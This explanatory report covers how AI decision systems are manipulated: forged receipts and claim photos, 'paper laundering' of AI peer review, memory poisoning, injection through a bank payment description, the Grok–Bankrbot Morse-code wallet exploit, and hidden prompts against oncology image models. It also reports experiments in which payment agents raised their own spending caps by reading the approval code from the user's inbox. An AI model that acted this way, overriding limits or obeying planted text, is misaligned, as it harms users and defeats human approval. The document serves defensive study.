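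Comparing documents with one another does little good if one person made them all. *How to tackle increasing AI fraud in insurance using blockchain* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a man in the Netherlands who backed several travel insurance claims with fabricated invoices, discharge summaries and stamped doctors' notes. The valve manufacturer's three-way match protects it only if the supplier writes just one of the three documents.

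Insurers publish how much fraud they detect, but not how much of it involved AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025), the Association of British Insurers counted at least 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, worth £1.16 billion. Aviva (2026) identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025 and reports that a growing number include AI-generated images and manipulated documents, but does not say how many. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) reports that detected fraud of all kinds rose 71%, from £50.9 million to £86.8 million, which Admiral attributes partly to better detection. The widely repeated 300% rise in deepfake claims does not isolate AI either. Ventavid, itself a vendor, traced it to an Allianz UK publication of May 2024 that counted cases involving consumer photo-editing apps.

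Estimates of the share of fake expense documents made with AI come from companies that sell fraud detection. One of them, AppZen, which checks expense claims for employers, found no AI-made receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. The share was about 14% that September, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025) by the accountants' institute ICAEW, which cites the Financial Times. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. That headline overstates the finding, because the percentage covers only fake documents that AppZen caught, and people can cheat on expenses without faking a document. The share would also rise if the detector got better at spotting AI images.

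AppZen counted 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming a total of $148,143, or only about $101 each. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes AppZen's technology chief as saying that fake receipts are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts, and that fraudsters keep the amounts on AI-made ones below automatic approval limits. The $101 average is consistent with the claim about approval limits, but many honest receipts are just as small.

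The evidence on refunds is thinner. *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (Modern Retail, 2026) reports that the head of the bedding company Boll & Branch spotted AI-made photos of torn sheets because the rip did not look like frayed cotton and one image had an AI watermark. He would have been less likely to notice better forgeries. Forter, a fraud-prevention vendor, says it stopped an $800,000 ring whose members bought cheap goods, generated pictures of them broken, and collected instant refunds while keeping the goods. Outlets differ on what a 15% increase reported by Forter refers to. *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) applies it to AI-doctored refund claims, while *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* (Home of Direct Commerce) applies it to returns abuse over six months. AI-made forgeries are reaching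 refund desks and claims departments, but these vendor figures are a poor guide to how many.

PYMNTS also reports a survey in which some employees had used AI to recreate lost receipts. Suppose an employee loses the receipt for a $30 taxi ride and has an image generator make a new one with the right date, route and fare. The employer owes the $30 and pays the correct amount, but the receipt is falsely made to look as if the taxi firm issued it. A receipt is good evidence because it comes from someone with nothing to gain from the expense claim. The employee has replaced that person's word with their own, and could have avoided the problem by labelling the image as a reconstruction.

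Photo editing turns into forgery more gradually. Verisk, a data company that sells to insurers, found in a survey that one in three consumers would consider altering a claim image or document to strengthen their case (*AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud*, 2026). Verisk lists lighting adjustments and blur repair among the everyday edits that now turn up in claims. The same lighting slider can make the evidence more accurate, by brightening a dark photo so that a real dent shows, or make it false, by deepening the shadows so that the dent looks worse.

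### Paper laundering

Criterion gaming means changing the features a model measures without changing the quality they are meant to indicate. Every word can be visible and every fact true, unlike with a keyword hidden in white text or a faked cracked bumper.

Baumann and colleagues tested this question on peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, and presented the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference. An AI reviewer reviewed each paper and rated it from 1 to 10. A second LLM used the review and the paper's source file to rewrite the whole paper in one pass, aiming for a higher rating. The AI reviewer then rated the new version. Nobody ran a new experiment or checked the rewrite. Baumann and colleagues call this process paper laundering, and it cost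 about $0.25 per paper.

The experiment covered 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Ratings rose by 0.45 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT reviewers tended to give larger increases than Claude. Both rewriting models were also GPT models, so this fits earlier evidence that models favour text like their own. On the reviewers' scale, 4 is just below acceptance and 6 is just above. An extra 0.45 is a little under a quarter of that gap, so it would rarely get a bad paper accepted but could easily decide the outcome for a borderline one.

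Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain to style. They found that the average rewrite added 52.4 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29.4. It added 33.5 emphatic words, such as "robust", and removed 23.0. They also compared the old and new versions of five papers that had gained at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, such as a more confident abstract or a longer list of contributions. But one rewrite contained a new section with invented accuracy figures, and another introduced a theorem without a proof.

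Those inventions are forged evidence, which makes the average gain hard to interpret. The prompts encouraged them by telling the rewriting model to resolve every weakness in the review and add missing content, without giving it any new data. The study has no comparison group of rewrites limited to style, so it cannot separate the effect of smoother prose from that of made-up results. It does show that ratings rose without any new research. The rewriting model also saw the reviewer's own comments, which an author would not normally have before submitting, though an author could get similar comments by running an AI reviewer first.

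A second AI reviewer is less of a safeguard than a second human reviewer. On these 60 papers, different human reviewers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.1 and Claude. The sample is small, but Baumann and colleagues' argument does not depend on the exact numbers. One way of rewriting papers raised ratings from all three models, while a trick that impresses one human reviewer may not impress another.

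### When gaming pays

Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions system could use the number of books to predict success. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The example comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, who define gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. They model it as a game with two moves. The organisation first publishes its rule. Each person, whose features are *x*, then decides whether to change them to *x′*, at a cost *c(x, x′)*. If acceptance is worth *g*, a person whom the rule would reject looks for the cheapest *x′* that it would accept and makes the change if

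$$c(x, x') < g.$$

If the cost equals the gain, the person does not change their features. The organisation aims to be right about *x*, the features people had before any gaming.

Suppose a company sets a test marked out of 100 and wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 70. Each applicant gains 10 from being accepted and loses 1 for each point they fake. If the pass mark is 70, an applicant with a true score of 65 will fake 5 points, losing 5 to gain 10. Anyone with a true score above 60 but below 70 gains by faking enough points to pass, while someone on exactly 60 would only break even.

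The company can allow for this by raising the pass mark to 80. The applicant on 65 would now have to spend 15 and gives up. Gaming is worthwhile only for applicants above 70, which restores the intended cutoff. An applicant on exactly 70 would break even and misses out, but if all scores are whole numbers, a pass mark of 79 avoids this. However, applicants between 70 and 80, who were already good enough, now have to game as well. An applicant on 72 has to spend 8 to get something worth 10, and if she refuses on principle, the company rejects her.

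If each faked point costs only 0.1, an applicant can fake up to 100 points for a total cost of 10. Even a pass mark of 100, the maximum score, would then exclude almost nobody. To pass only applicants whose real score is at least 70, the company would need an impossible pass mark of 170.

| Pass mark | Cost per point | Who passes | Who has to game to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | Everyone above 60 | Those between 60 and 70 |
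| 80 | 1 | Everyone above 70 | Those between 70 and 80 |
| 70 | 0.1 | Everyone | Everyone below 70 |
| 100 | 0.1 | Everyone above 0 | Everyone below 100 |

If the pass mark is *t*, gaming costs *k* per point and acceptance is worth *g*, the rule accepts everyone above *t* − *g*/*k*. This assumes that *k* is the same for everybody. If it isn't, gaming can reverse the order of two applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 80. An applicant with a score of 65 and a cost of 0.5 per point can reach it at a total cost of 7.5, while an applicant with a score of 74 and a cost of 2 per point would need 12. If acceptance is worth more than 7.5 but less than 12 to both, only the lower scorer gets in. The test then partly selects for low gaming costs.

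Generative AI lowers *k*, and $0.25 is very little to pay for a better chance at a leading conference. However, the example lets applicants buy as many points as they can afford, whereas laundering raised scores by less than half a point on average. If every paper gained 0.45 points, the conference could raise its acceptance threshold by 0.45 and accept the same papers as before. In the experiment, some papers gained a point or more while others scored lower than before, so no single adjustment would restore the original ranking.

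Hardt and colleagues doubt that a rule can stay secret for long, because rules leak and outsiders, such as a regular supplier, can infer them from past decisions. They prefer to design the rule with gaming in mind. For a broad class of cost functions, which includes the one for buying books, they give an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible under gaming. Even the best possible accuracy can be poor, as it is when a point costs 0.1. For cost functions in general, they prove that no efficient method can reliably get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than those close to it.

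The organisation can also discourage gaming by checking. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies that lever as audit risk. In the example, a one-in-four chance of a penalty worth 40 is an expected loss of 10, which cancels the whole gain from faking even when the points are very easy to get. But an auditor can only penalise what is false or forbidden. The parents with the full attic really own the books, and Baumann and colleagues note that authors can launder a paper without breaking any current conference policy.

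### Is gaming only good presentation?

Baumann and colleagues argue that laundering suits the text to the AI reviewer's preferences without adding substance, and exposes authors to charges of misconduct over content they never checked. This is their reply to the possible objection that an AI rewrite is the same polishing applicants and authors have always done, with less effort. They add that even clearer papers would have a drawback if they all started to sound alike. In their measurements, the laundered papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals.

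The reply is convincing about invented results but less so about style. The AI reviewer's instructions listed clarity as a factor to consider, so a clearer paper could fairly receive a slightly higher rating. Hardt and colleagues' model doesn't help decide how much higher. In their model, whether a decision is correct depends on the original *x*, so an applicant who gets from 65 to 70 by studying counts as wrongly accepted, just like one who bought the answers.

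The objection holds for some truthful AI rewrites of a résumé but not for others. Suppose the applicant once ran a team of six and mentioned it in the middle of a long paragraph about something else. The rewrite moves it to the top, and the model, which had missed it, raises the rating. The decision is now more accurate, and the employer has no reason to complain. Suppose instead that the rewrite changes "helped with the stock count" to "contributed to inventory management". The new wording is still true and may also raise the rating, but it adds no information about the applicant.

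One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the same kind of rewrite would help someone without the quality in question just as much. Moving team leadership to the top of the page requires having led a team, but anyone who has ever counted stock can claim to have contributed to inventory management. By this standard, the objection succeeds for the first rewrite and fails for the second. Whether a rewrite is gaming also depends on the job. If an employer treats a copywriter's résumé as a writing sample, even correcting the grammar is gaming, because it makes the applicant's writing look better without improving their ability. For a warehouse job, the same corrections may remove a handicap unrelated to the work.

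A rewrite can count as gaming without its author being dishonest. If a model rates fluent, AI-sounding prose above plain prose for a warehouse job, honest applicants will need to submit it, much like those between 70 and 80 in the example. The employer chose the measure and has more power than any applicant to change it.

### Why defences against instructions do not help

Fences around a document, role markers and training such as FIDS all try to stop text in the document from acting as a command. Hidden keywords, forged receipts and laundered papers can work without acting as commands, because the model is supposed to treat them as data. A perfect fence around the van claim would still let the cracked bumper reach the model, and a model trained to point out foreign instructions would find none. Making the model more obedient to its owner doesn't help either, because it would then count the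 books in the attic more reliably.

Other measures help, but each works against a different kind of manipulation. Giving the model an image of the page removes white-text keywords but does not expose a doctored photo. To catch the photo, the organisation needs evidence that the claimant does not control, such as the original picture of the van or an independent record. Neither measure works against a résumé whose contents are all visible and true. In that case, the employer has to use a test that is much easier for people who have the skill than for those who lack it, such as an hour of supervised work in place of a covering letter.

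## What changes when the model can remember and act?

A doctored résumé or forged receipt usually affects one decision, because the next case starts with a clean prompt. The effects can go beyond that decision if the model has stored information or tools. Text from one case can turn up in another when the model reads from, and often writes to, a memory, a knowledge base or a customer's file. Tools let the model make payments, send messages and edit records. An LLM that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps is called an AI agent.

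### How a planted item reaches later cases

An LLM by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers add memory by saving notes after each session and copying some of them into later prompts. Stored-content poisoning means planting content in a store like this so that later decisions will draw on it. For example, the valve supplier's March invoice might falsely state that the warehouse confirms this supplier's deliveries by phone.

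1. The model, or a separate program that summarises each session, writes a note about the supplier that includes the phone confirmations.
2. The note goes into the supplier's file without the invoice around it. It now looks like something the company knows, in the company's own records.
3. In April, software searches the file for notes related to the new invoice and copies them into the prompt.
4. The model treats the missing delivery note as normal and returns "match".

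The April invoice itself can contain nothing suspicious, so a clerk who inspects it will not detect the attack. If the note goes into a knowledge base that several departments share, it can also affect cases unrelated to the person who planted it.

Ordinary companies already try something similar on AI assistants. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A "Summarize with AI" button on a web page opens the visitor's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this instruction as part of the user's own message, unlike an instruction hidden in a document.

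Microsoft's researchers found these prompts by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They counted over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the senders were real businesses, and the researchers traced the practice to free tools that marketers can add to a website.

These figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. Its example of serious harm, a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical. But the search covered only links in emails, so the number of websites with such buttons could be much larger.

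### What the controlled experiments found

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of the effect separately. They put an attack into documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and checked whether six models saved a false memory about the user. They then started new conversations without the document and tested whether software retrieved the memory and whether the model acted on it.

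Some of the false memories were meant to change an agent's actions, for example how it handled files. When the model controlled the memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The software retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of related tasks, but for only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a related task had brought the memory into the prompt, the models did what the attacker wanted 60% to 89% of the time. An attack succeeds only if the memory is saved, retrieved and acted on, so the overall success rate on related tasks was lower, between 3% and 66% depending on the model.

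Sonnet had the lowest rate of use, but still 60%. It resisted mostly by refusing to save the memory, and much less by rejecting one already stored. If several agents share a memory store, the least resistant one can save a memory that the others will act on.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested how text planted in one task affects an agent's later tasks. In their example, an email falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, whereas an agent that saves the "preference" could leak every later one. In their main experiment, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 sequences of tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. The researchers added the attacker's text only once, to something the agent read during the first task. They tested five memory systems with both plain text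 and text that another model had refined for that system. Each cell below gives the result for plain text, then for refined text.

| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the item | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
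| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

Four of the five systems stored the item almost every time, so the differences between them come mostly from what happened after storage. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session but returns short statements of fact when the agent searches, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those statements did not include the attack. A company could therefore change its exposure greatly by changing its memory software, as it could by changing its PDF converter.

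The agent obeyed the refined text more often in later tasks than in the task where it read the text. With Graphiti, it obeyed in 9.3% of later tasks and 4.3% of the original ones. With Mem0, the figures were 21.0% and 9.7%. This is partly because the researchers selected the wording for its later effect, but an attacker could do the same. A company that tests an agent by giving it a poisoned document and checking only how it behaves during that task would miss most of these attacks.

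Deleting the original note may not be enough either. When an agent acts on a planted item, the memory system may save a record of that action, which looks like a precedent. When the attack text was refined, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved the attack retrieved at least one of these later copies, sometimes alongside the original. In the valve company's file, an April approval without a delivery note would support another such approval in May.

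A full memory offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded each system with about 50 ordinary conversations before a mixed set of tasks, agents obeyed the planted item in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But a low rate per task can add up over a long run. Memora had the 5.3% rate, and 45% of its runs included at least one affected task.

A planted memory can also make the model leave things out. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers planted a single line that assistants could mistake for the user's preference. Two of the five models saved it every time and then dropped critical information from most later answers, usually without telling the user. When a question involved a trade-off, two models picked an option without explaining it in 80% to 95% of answers after a planted preference, but never did so with a neutral memory. A missing warning is harder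 for a claims handler to catch than a false statement in a summary, because there is no statement to check against the file.

### A payment reference as an attack

A company's ordinary records can cause this problem even without a special memory feature, because they persist and outsiders write parts of them. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test their security firm, Blue41, ran on the Dutch digital bank bunq. A tester sent a customer €0.02 and put crafted text in the transfer's description field, where people normally write something like "rent for May". The bank stored the transfer and its description with the customer's other transactions.

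The text had no effect until the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, including the description, and passed them to the LLM, which treated the text as instructions. The assistant then showed the customer a fake request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions, so it was much more believable than an ordinary phishing email.

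bunq already had filters against prompt injection. They failed because the description resembled ordinary transaction data when the filter examined it alone. Vissers and Van hamme write that they and the bank later confirmed that its changes had fixed the problem. Their account describes one controlled demonstration and gives no success rate, and Blue41 has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, it establishes that a stranger could place text in a bank's records for two cents and have the bank's assistant obey it later. Support messages, notes on customers and payment references in company ledgers have the same weakness if an LLM reads them.

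### When a judgement becomes an action

The assistant at bunq could only produce a message, but an agent with tools can act on a wrong judgement immediately. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient, and ordinary software carries it out. Planted memories can also affect which tool the agent uses. *MemMorph* (2026) planted records that read like technical facts, incident reports and policy recommendations. These led agents to choose the attacker's preferred tool more than 70% of the time on eight of the ten models tested.

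Companies often put a limit on such actions and require a person to approve anything above it. On 1 November 2026, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* reported that nine of ten frontier models had got round user-set policies to lift their spending caps. Nobody attacked the agents in the test that produced this result, although the headline suggests an attack.

In *I-HITL* (2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale ran three experiments with a commercial wallet for AI agents from the payments company Circle. To raise the wallet's spending cap, someone has to enter a one-time code that Circle emails to the user. The researchers gave each agent access to both the wallet and the user's email.

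| The agent's task | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices that exceed the cap | None | Nine of ten models raised the cap themselves in at least one run |
| Pay invoices that exceed the cap | Emails urging the agent to raise the cap | No clear change in how often models raised it |
| Summarise the inbox | Emails impersonating the user and asking for a payment | Qwen and DeepSeek models often raised the cap and paid; Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once; newer Gemini, GPT and Claude models largely resisted |

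"At least one run" is a low threshold, and some models raised the cap only rarely. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never raised it. It always paid up to the limit and told the user which invoices remained. In the second experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often when an attacker's email encouraged it, because they recognised the email as a likely injection and referred the matter to the user.

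The newer models were therefore fairly good at refusing a stranger but less reliable at respecting a limit that blocked their own task. Overriding a limit may be more troubling for a company than obeying a stranger, because the agent was trying to do what the user had asked, so a filter for malicious text would find nothing. It also breaks a different condition of decision integrity, since the agent changed the limit without authority, even if every invoice is genuine.

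The email code was supposed to prove that a person had approved the change, but it proved only access to the inbox, which the agent had. Breckenridge and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that no approval procedure can guarantee that the person approved if every message between the person and the service passes through a system that the agent controls. The agent can read the messages meant for the person, work out what the person would have sent, and send it. After the researchers contacted Circle, the company added a warning to its documentation against giving agents access to that inbox.

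### When one agent's output becomes another's input

In May 2026, an attacker took tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet by getting one AI system to send a command to another. The wallet was linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok publicly replied with an English translation, which was a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot, a bot that moves cryptocurrency on command. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens.

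FinBox's *Infinite Loop#31*, a newsletter from a lending software company, puts the loss at $204,000. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000 at the time of the transfer, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. The FinBox figure is the amount that left the wallet, but a Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds came back, which would leave a loss of roughly $31,000 to $40,000 on CryptoSlate's valuation.

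FinBox also describes the bot that paid as Grok's own, which obscures the fact that Grok could write posts while Bankr's system had the authority to move the money. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and the developer said that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. That rule is reasonable for a person's account, but Grok's account posts replies to strangers, so anyone who could get Grok to write a particular sentence could spend from its wallet. Bankrbot was a confused deputy, because it used the account holder's authority to do what the attacker wanted.

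Bankless reports that a user had already manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (another cryptocurrency) in trading fees soon after the token's launch. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the developer said that a later rewrite of the software omitted the block. The attacker had also reportedly sent the wallet a membership token that widened its transfer privileges. If so, a stranger could expand the wallet's privileges just by sending it a token.

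The same kind of hand-off occurs inside companies. One agent reads incoming documents, another assesses the case, and a third carries out the decision. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) explains that a more powerful agent may accept a weaker agent's summary without checking what authority lies behind it. The first agent can therefore be a risk even if it looks safe because it has no power to pay. In the valve company, a document reader that wrote "finance has approved an exception for this supplier" would have made the supplier's claim look like an internal report.

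Manipulation can weaken as a judgement passes along a chain of agents. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) gave an agent ten real social media comments about each of 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns. The comments moved its stance towards their position by 0.171 on average, but more than half of this shift had disappeared by the third agent in the chain. More of the shift remained when every agent could read the comments, and agents largely discounted a stance that arrived without reasons.

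This fading is encouraging for decisions that depend on how strongly an agent holds an opinion, although even a small remaining shift can matter in a borderline case. It is less reassuring when an agent passes on an order. A payment instruction is either valid or invalid, so the manipulation didn't weaken when it passed from Grok to Bankrbot. The fading also makes the manipulation harder to trace. The agents almost never repeated the comments' claims, so an auditor who read only their transcripts would miss the attack.

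Restrictions can also get lost between agents. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a company that must send a vendor summary before a deadline. One agent finds that the summary needs a security review and that nobody has approved it, but the next agent receives only an instruction to send it. This example involves no attack, but an attacker who knew that conditions tend to get lost this way would have less work to do.

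*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows on n8n, a platform for linking business software, and found that LLM outputs frequently reach outside services through automated steps. Many workflows include checks, but these don't necessarily compare the output with the source. For example, a check can confirm that an invoice amount is in the right format even if the amount is wrong.

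Chains of actions that cross company boundaries are even harder to reconstruct. Fortune (2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. If the agent buys it anyway, each company involved can verify only the part of the transaction it saw, and nothing in their records connects the charge to the original task.

### Why authority sets the largest loss

Let *A* be the most a workflow can pay at once without human approval (just under $15,000 at the valve company), *N* the number of payments it can make before someone checks, and *B* all the money it can reach. The largest possible loss is

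$$L_{\max} = \min(N \times A,\; B).$$

This formula does not include the model's error rate. Average losses will be lower if attackers fool the model once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100, but a successful attacker can still take just as much.

Attackers can also try again. For *APort Vault* (2026), researchers ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes for people who could get money out of a live AI payment agent. They received 4,272 attempts in one week. If each attempt had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, about four would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be almost 99%. A low error rate helps most when attempts are few, or when the company notices failed attempts and blocks the sender.

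Memory increases *N*. Suppose the supplier's false note about phone confirmations stays in the file for a year, and each month the supplier delivers 28 valves and bills for 40. Every invoice is for $14,200, so none goes to a clerk. The company loses $4,260 a month, or $51,120 over the year, from one successful attack. A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total loss unless the company also limits the sum of payments or counts the valves from time to time.

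Tools can increase *A*. In the Cornell Tech and Yale experiments, an agent that could read the inbox could raise its spending cap, so the real limit was whatever the wallet held. To find *A*, a company has to consider what the agent could obtain by combining all its permissions, including access to email and stored passwords, and not just what its payment settings allow.

The error rate still matters for routine costs. If a refund desk caps each refund at $20 and handles a million a year, frequent small mistakes could cost more than a rare large theft. An agent with no payment tool can also cause a loss through the people who rely on it. bunq's assistant couldn't move money, but a customer who trusted its login request could have given a thief access to the whole account.

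## What kinds of wrong decision result, and who bears the harm?

The formula for the largest loss includes only the company's money. Manipulated decisions also harm people outside the company, such as an applicant who misses an interview or a patient whose tumour goes unreported, and these people rarely see how the workflow handled their case. The table sorts the failures by what happens to the case. Some failures can violate either of two conditions of decision integrity, depending on whether the attacker used forged evidence or a hidden instruction.

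| Failure | Condition usually broken | Who bears the harm | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval | True evidence or authorised rule | The organisation, and honest rivals if places are limited | The organisation, when the goods or the new employee disappoint |
| False rejection | True evidence | The person rejected | That person, though seldom the cause |
| Changed ranking | Authorised rule | Whoever drops below the cut-off | Almost nobody |
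| Wrong routing or urgency | True evidence or authorised rule | People who wait longer | Staff who handle the case next |
| Suppressed alarm | True evidence or authorised rule | Patients, customers, the public | Often nobody until the damage is done |
| Corrupted record | Faithful record | Later users of the record | Someone who knows what it should contain |
| Correct outcome, false reasons | Faithful record | Anyone who relies on the reasons | Someone who checks the reasons as well as the result |
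| Flooded review queue | None at first, then the authorised rule if staff skip checks | Everyone in the queue | The organisation, quickly |

### A thousand applicants for twenty places

An overpaid valve invoice costs only the company. In hiring, where the number of places is fixed, honest applicants bear much of the harm.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 interviews, which gives each a 2% chance. Ten of them manipulate their résumés and raise their chance to 50%. On average they take 5 places, a quarter of the shortlist, although they are 1% of the applicants. Without cheating, they would have taken 0.2 places between them. The other 990 applicants would have had 19.8 places and now have 15, so they lose

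$$990 \times 0.02 - 15 = 4.8 \text{ places}.$$

An honest applicant's chance falls from 2% to about 1.5%.

This assumes that the ten are typical of the pool, that nobody catches them, and that the company doesn't add places. The 50% is invented. In the résumé experiments, some added sentences did much better and others barely worked. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the ten will take between three and seven places about 89% of the time. But if they all used the same trick on the same model, they may well succeed or fail together. The average would still be five places, but the usual result would be closer to ten or none.

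The loss is also spread less evenly than the fall from 2% to 1.5% suggests. If the model otherwise ranks applicants by merit and five cheats jump to the top, the applicants who would have come sixteenth to twentieth lose their interviews. The honest applicants below them are unaffected, since they would not have been interviewed anyway.

The company can partly correct the false approvals, because interviewers will meet the five cheats and may turn them down. It can't correct its failure to invite the five people it should have, because it never finds out how good they were.

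### Getting someone else rejected

The displaced applicants are rejected as a side effect, but sometimes rejection is the attacker's aim. In a court complaint, Google (2023) accused two people of using at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, apparently to remove rival T-shirt sellers from its search results. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) reports that the defendants ignored the lawsuit and the judge entered a default judgment, so nobody contested the evidence. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* puts the damage at over 100,000 businesses' websites and millions of dollars. The number of businesses is probably smaller, because the complaint counts web addresses and one shop can have hundreds.

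The case did not depend on an LLM, but any workflow that acts on reports about other people gives their rivals the same opportunity. Political opponents also use it. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes a coordinated campaign against Facebook pages that preserve recordings of Bangladesh's 2024 uprising.

Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* describes a more elaborate method. It investigates the cases of five journalists and activists in Bangladesh whose Facebook accounts Meta suspended on 21 and 22 May 2026. All five described a similar sequence, in which strangers contacted them and drew them into conversations containing material that Meta bans, and the suspension followed soon afterwards. Meta cited adult sexual solicitation in three cases and human exploitation in one, and the fifth victim never learned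 the reason. A network that supports the ousted Awami League party claimed responsibility for a wider campaign, but Dismislab could not verify the claim.

If the victims are right, Meta applied its own rule to false evidence, a conversation staged to make an innocent person look like an offender. Dismislab could not establish whether AI played a part in these suspensions, and Meta did not answer its questions. Meta had expanded its AI enforcement that March, announcing that the systems caught twice as much solicitation content as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Even if those figures are right, a system can do well on ordinary content and still fail on a staged case.

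Attackers in Serbia may have gotten Instagram accounts suspended by sending them fake followers. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026) collected testimony from twenty users, including journalists and activists, whose accounts Meta had suspended. Many of the accounts had suddenly gained large numbers of fake followers, which could make it look as if the owners had bought them. This doesn't explain every case, since Meta suspended some accounts that had no surge, and at least one outlet had a surge and kept its account. The attacks usually began on Friday evenings, probably to slow the response. Most victims got their accounts back once a person looked at the case, but almost none received a clear explanation.

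TikTok denies that a campaign of reports can decide a case. In a reply published in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, it says that it acts on violations, not on the number of reports, and that the allegations by Ethiopian creators rest on a few anecdotes. The point about anecdotes is fair. But TikTok also says that it reviews videos that users report, so an attacker can choose which videos are reviewed, and any review process makes some mistakes. If TikTok's process wrongly removes 1% of the innocent videos it reviews, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who gets 100 of a creator's innocent videos reviewed has a 63% chance of getting at least one removed.

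Some platforms count the false reports they catch. In the second half of 2023, YouTube rejected 6.17% of the removal requests from its public copyright form as likely false claims of ownership, and it lists competitors among those who often make such claims. The share was still above 6% in 2025, according to a TorrentFreak article of June 2026. These figures exclude false claims that YouTube accepted.

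### Missed tumours and invented bleeding

When an attack suppresses an alarm, nobody has a reason to go back to a scan that the model has called healthy. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested 594 such attacks on four models that can interpret images. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of skin. The attacks placed text in the prompt or in an image, telling the model to report that the organ was healthy.

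| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

With GPT-4o and Reka Core, text that a person would easily overlook did about as much harm as text in plain view. Clusmann and colleagues also tried defences, such as having a second copy of the model look for malicious content. The only one that worked to any extent was instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave ethically, which cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

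Much newer models have replaced these four, none of which was accurate enough to read scans alone. Their ordinary mistakes would also have hidden the attack. Without an attack, Claude 3 Opus still missed 35% of the cancers, so roughly half of its misses under attack would probably have happened anyway. A hospital investigating one missed tumour could not tell from the result whether the attack had caused the miss.

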